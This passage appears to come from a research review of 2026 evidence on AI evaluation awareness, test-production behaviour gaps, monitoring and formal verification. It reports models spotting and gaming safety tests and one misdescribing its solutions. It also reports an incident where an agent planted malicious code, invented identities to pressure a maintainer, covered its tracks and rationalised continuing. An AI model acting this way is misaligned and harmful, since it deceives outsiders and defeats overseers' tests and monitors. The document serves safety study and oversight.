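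Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies here, because a model that can classify a transcript when asked may never raise the question during its own work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measured this difference in simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of alignment. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

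*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. According to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), OpenAI said in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

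AI agents sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The right purpose and a wrong one moved its performance in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

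*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more familiar problem, in which a newer model behaved better when told it was being tested. When a programming task included a line saying it belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. The previous version barely changed (53% compared with 57%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the added line hints at the purpose of the test.

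These findings support Bengio and colleagues' claim that tests predict behaviour in real use poorly. They give less support to the assumption that the error always makes models look safer. If Hsu and Arnesen's result holds for other developers, some tests have made agents look more dangerous than they are, as critics of excessive pessimism would expect.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran cyber exercises in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

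In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

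The conditions were unusual. The institute had left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet except to download tools. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of the model's 43 runs in total.

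This is little evidence of how often a customer's model would misbehave, since customers get the classifiers. It is better evidence about training, which was almost the only remaining restraint on the model, and it supports the January 2025 judgment that no method is reliable. It matches the UN panel's sentence less closely, because that sentence is about agents that "violate instructions" and the model had no explicit instruction to violate.

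Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute then tested, in simulation, whether Mythos 5 would continue the attack when given evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When the record of a long task outgrows what an agent can read at once, software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, adding up to 16 pieces of such evidence. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person.

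Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. The researchers emphasise those three runs, and an agent that ignores a plain prohibition 12% of the time is far from reliable, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But the fall from 25 to three also shows that an explicit prohibition restrained this model far better than information about harm did.

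Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Asked about this directly, it cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers also use such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world. All the invalid arguments the researchers recorded favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

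This evidence is stronger than the anecdotes that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, because nobody staged the original attack, and those who replayed it varied the information and counted the results. The evidence also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that minor jobs would reveal a dangerous system, because Mythos 5 could answer questions about the attack sensibly and then carry it out. Their preference for defences outside the model seems better supported, since running the exercise without internet access would have kept the attack away from real people.

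### Did training improve the newer models?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
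|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult, so a more capable model with the same training might have carried it out. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

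Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also recognised the exercise as an alignment test far more often. The researchers therefore can't say whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. A simple calculation shows what the second explanation would require. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of the scenarios, and attacks at rate *r* in the rest:

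$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - a) \times r$$

Opus 5's observed rate was 1%. If it recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests, its rate in the others would be 5%, still much lower than Mythos 5's 60%. For awareness to explain the whole improvement, Opus 5 would have had to recognise more than 98% of them. That seems unlikely, but the calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting a scenario is. If the most tempting scenarios also look the most artificial, the model could still be dangerous in a real situation that was just as tempting.

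Some evidence suggests that training explains the models' conduct. In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. In another analysis, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training methods substantially shape this behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing over whether training or awareness explains the newer models' conduct, but both factors probably contributed.

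The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own replication of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The institute had measured 1% or less for the two newer models. The scenarios differed, and in Anthropic's version the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Still, a regulator who had seen only one of these results would judge Opus 5 very differently depending on which one it was.

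*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a December finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it misdescribed some of its solutions, and it cheated on an ordinary task that was not designed as a trap. Critics who find the assessments too gloomy can fairly cite the trend towards less cheating, but not yet as evidence that training is reliable.

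### What tests before release missed

The clearest support for the "evaluation gap" is an admission by a developer, Anthropic, that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. In one of the resulting incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

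Running more of the usual tests would probably not have helped much. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of roughly one run in 23,500. If failures occurred at random at that rate, a batch of 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of containing even one. The failures actually depended on the situation, and a close imitation of the right one produced harmful actions about 80% of the time, so the difficulty was thinking of that situation in advance.

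Short reviews have a similar weakness. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. It concludes that control should rest mainly on staged release and continued monitoring. Dobbe similarly argues that safety has to be established in the setting where people use a system.

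Monitoring also has problems. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the first three incidents, new ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The plan was visible in that reasoning, along with the mistaken excuse for it, unlike in Google's case, where an accidental penalty had led a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

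The UK AI Security Institute has also warned British policymakers that monitoring is developing too slowly to keep up with the models, as AIAIAI.FYI reported in December. This supports the UN panel's public warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace", at least for monitoring. The panel's claim that reliable control methods "are lacking" is also reasonably well supported. The blocking monitors are a promising exception, but their developer tested them on incidents it already knew about.

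### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

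This is evidence both that the training was weak and that the tests worked. OpenAI had trained the model to behave well but got one that it considered unfit to release, even though GPT-6 Astra had come out the same month, so progress from one version to the next isn't automatic. But OpenAI found the problem through testing before the public had access, and acted on the results at some commercial cost. This is relevant for anyone who reads the February 2026 report as dismissing tests before release.

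The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the tests can catch something, but it doesn't show how many badly behaved models they would pass, so it falls short of assurance. Suppose a test catches 90% of badly behaved models that don't recognise it as a test, but only 10% of those that do. It would catch 50% of them if half recognised it, but only 18% if 90% did. A company could therefore see fewer alarms each year and conclude that its training was improving, when its models were only getting better at recognising tests.

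It also depended on the company's willingness to accept the result, and Dobbe would count that willingness as part of the system's safety. Tucker and colleagues' concern about self-assessment also applies, because OpenAI set the standard and judged its own model against it.

### Guarantees for programs and for models

Even a perfect test record falls short of a guarantee. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of the institute's scenarios. If its true rate were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempts would be

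$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

If the true rate of attempts is about 1% per run, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 5%, so the clean record can't rule out a rate just below 1%. An agent that did 10,000 such jobs could still make up to about 100 attempts. The runs also weren't fully independent, since the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If repeating a scenario added no information, the limit would be about 3%. Neither limit applies to situations unlike the scenarios, or to a model that behaves differently once it stops suspecting a test.

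A mathematical proof can give more assurance than testing because it covers every case it describes, including those nobody has tried. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program complies. This used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

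The proofs give a guarantee of the form "System X will not do Y", which Bengio's team said computer scientists could not give. But that statement was about general-purpose AI, and here X is an ordinary program. A neural network wrote the proofs, but they don't show how the network itself will behave. They limit the statement if someone applies it to software in general, but do not contradict it for AI models.

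Extending such proofs from programs to models is difficult for two reasons. First, a proof needs an exact definition of the behaviour it rules out. Memory errors have one, but nobody has a comparable definition for deceiving a software maintainer, which can consist of polite and individually harmless messages. Second, a model has too many possible inputs to check them all. If it reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, it could receive 10<sup>50</sup> different prompts of just ten units. Proofs about programs avoid checking every input by using the structure of the code, but researchers mostly don't understand a model's workings well enough to do the same.

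In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of very small networks, similar in design to language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. Better understanding of how a network worked led to shorter proofs and tighter limits, so progress in interpretability could eventually help researchers prove how larger models will behave. But small unexplained errors accumulated through the calculation, which is a serious obstacle for larger models. No comparable proof appears to exist for a leading language model's behaviour, and the UN panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" about agents remains correct.

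Proofs about ordinary programs may still help to control models, because the software that confines an agent is an ordinary program. Engineers could try to prove that a gateway never lets an agent's traffic reach the internet, whatever the agent attempts. They wouldn't have to understand the model or define deception. This supports the arguments of both Dobbe and Narayanan and Kapoor.

Such a proof would have helped in some of the recent incidents but not all. In Anthropic's four cases, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and a verified gateway with the right settings would have kept the models from reaching it. In the institute's July exercise, staff had opened internet access on purpose, so the gateway would have followed its settings and let the attack through.
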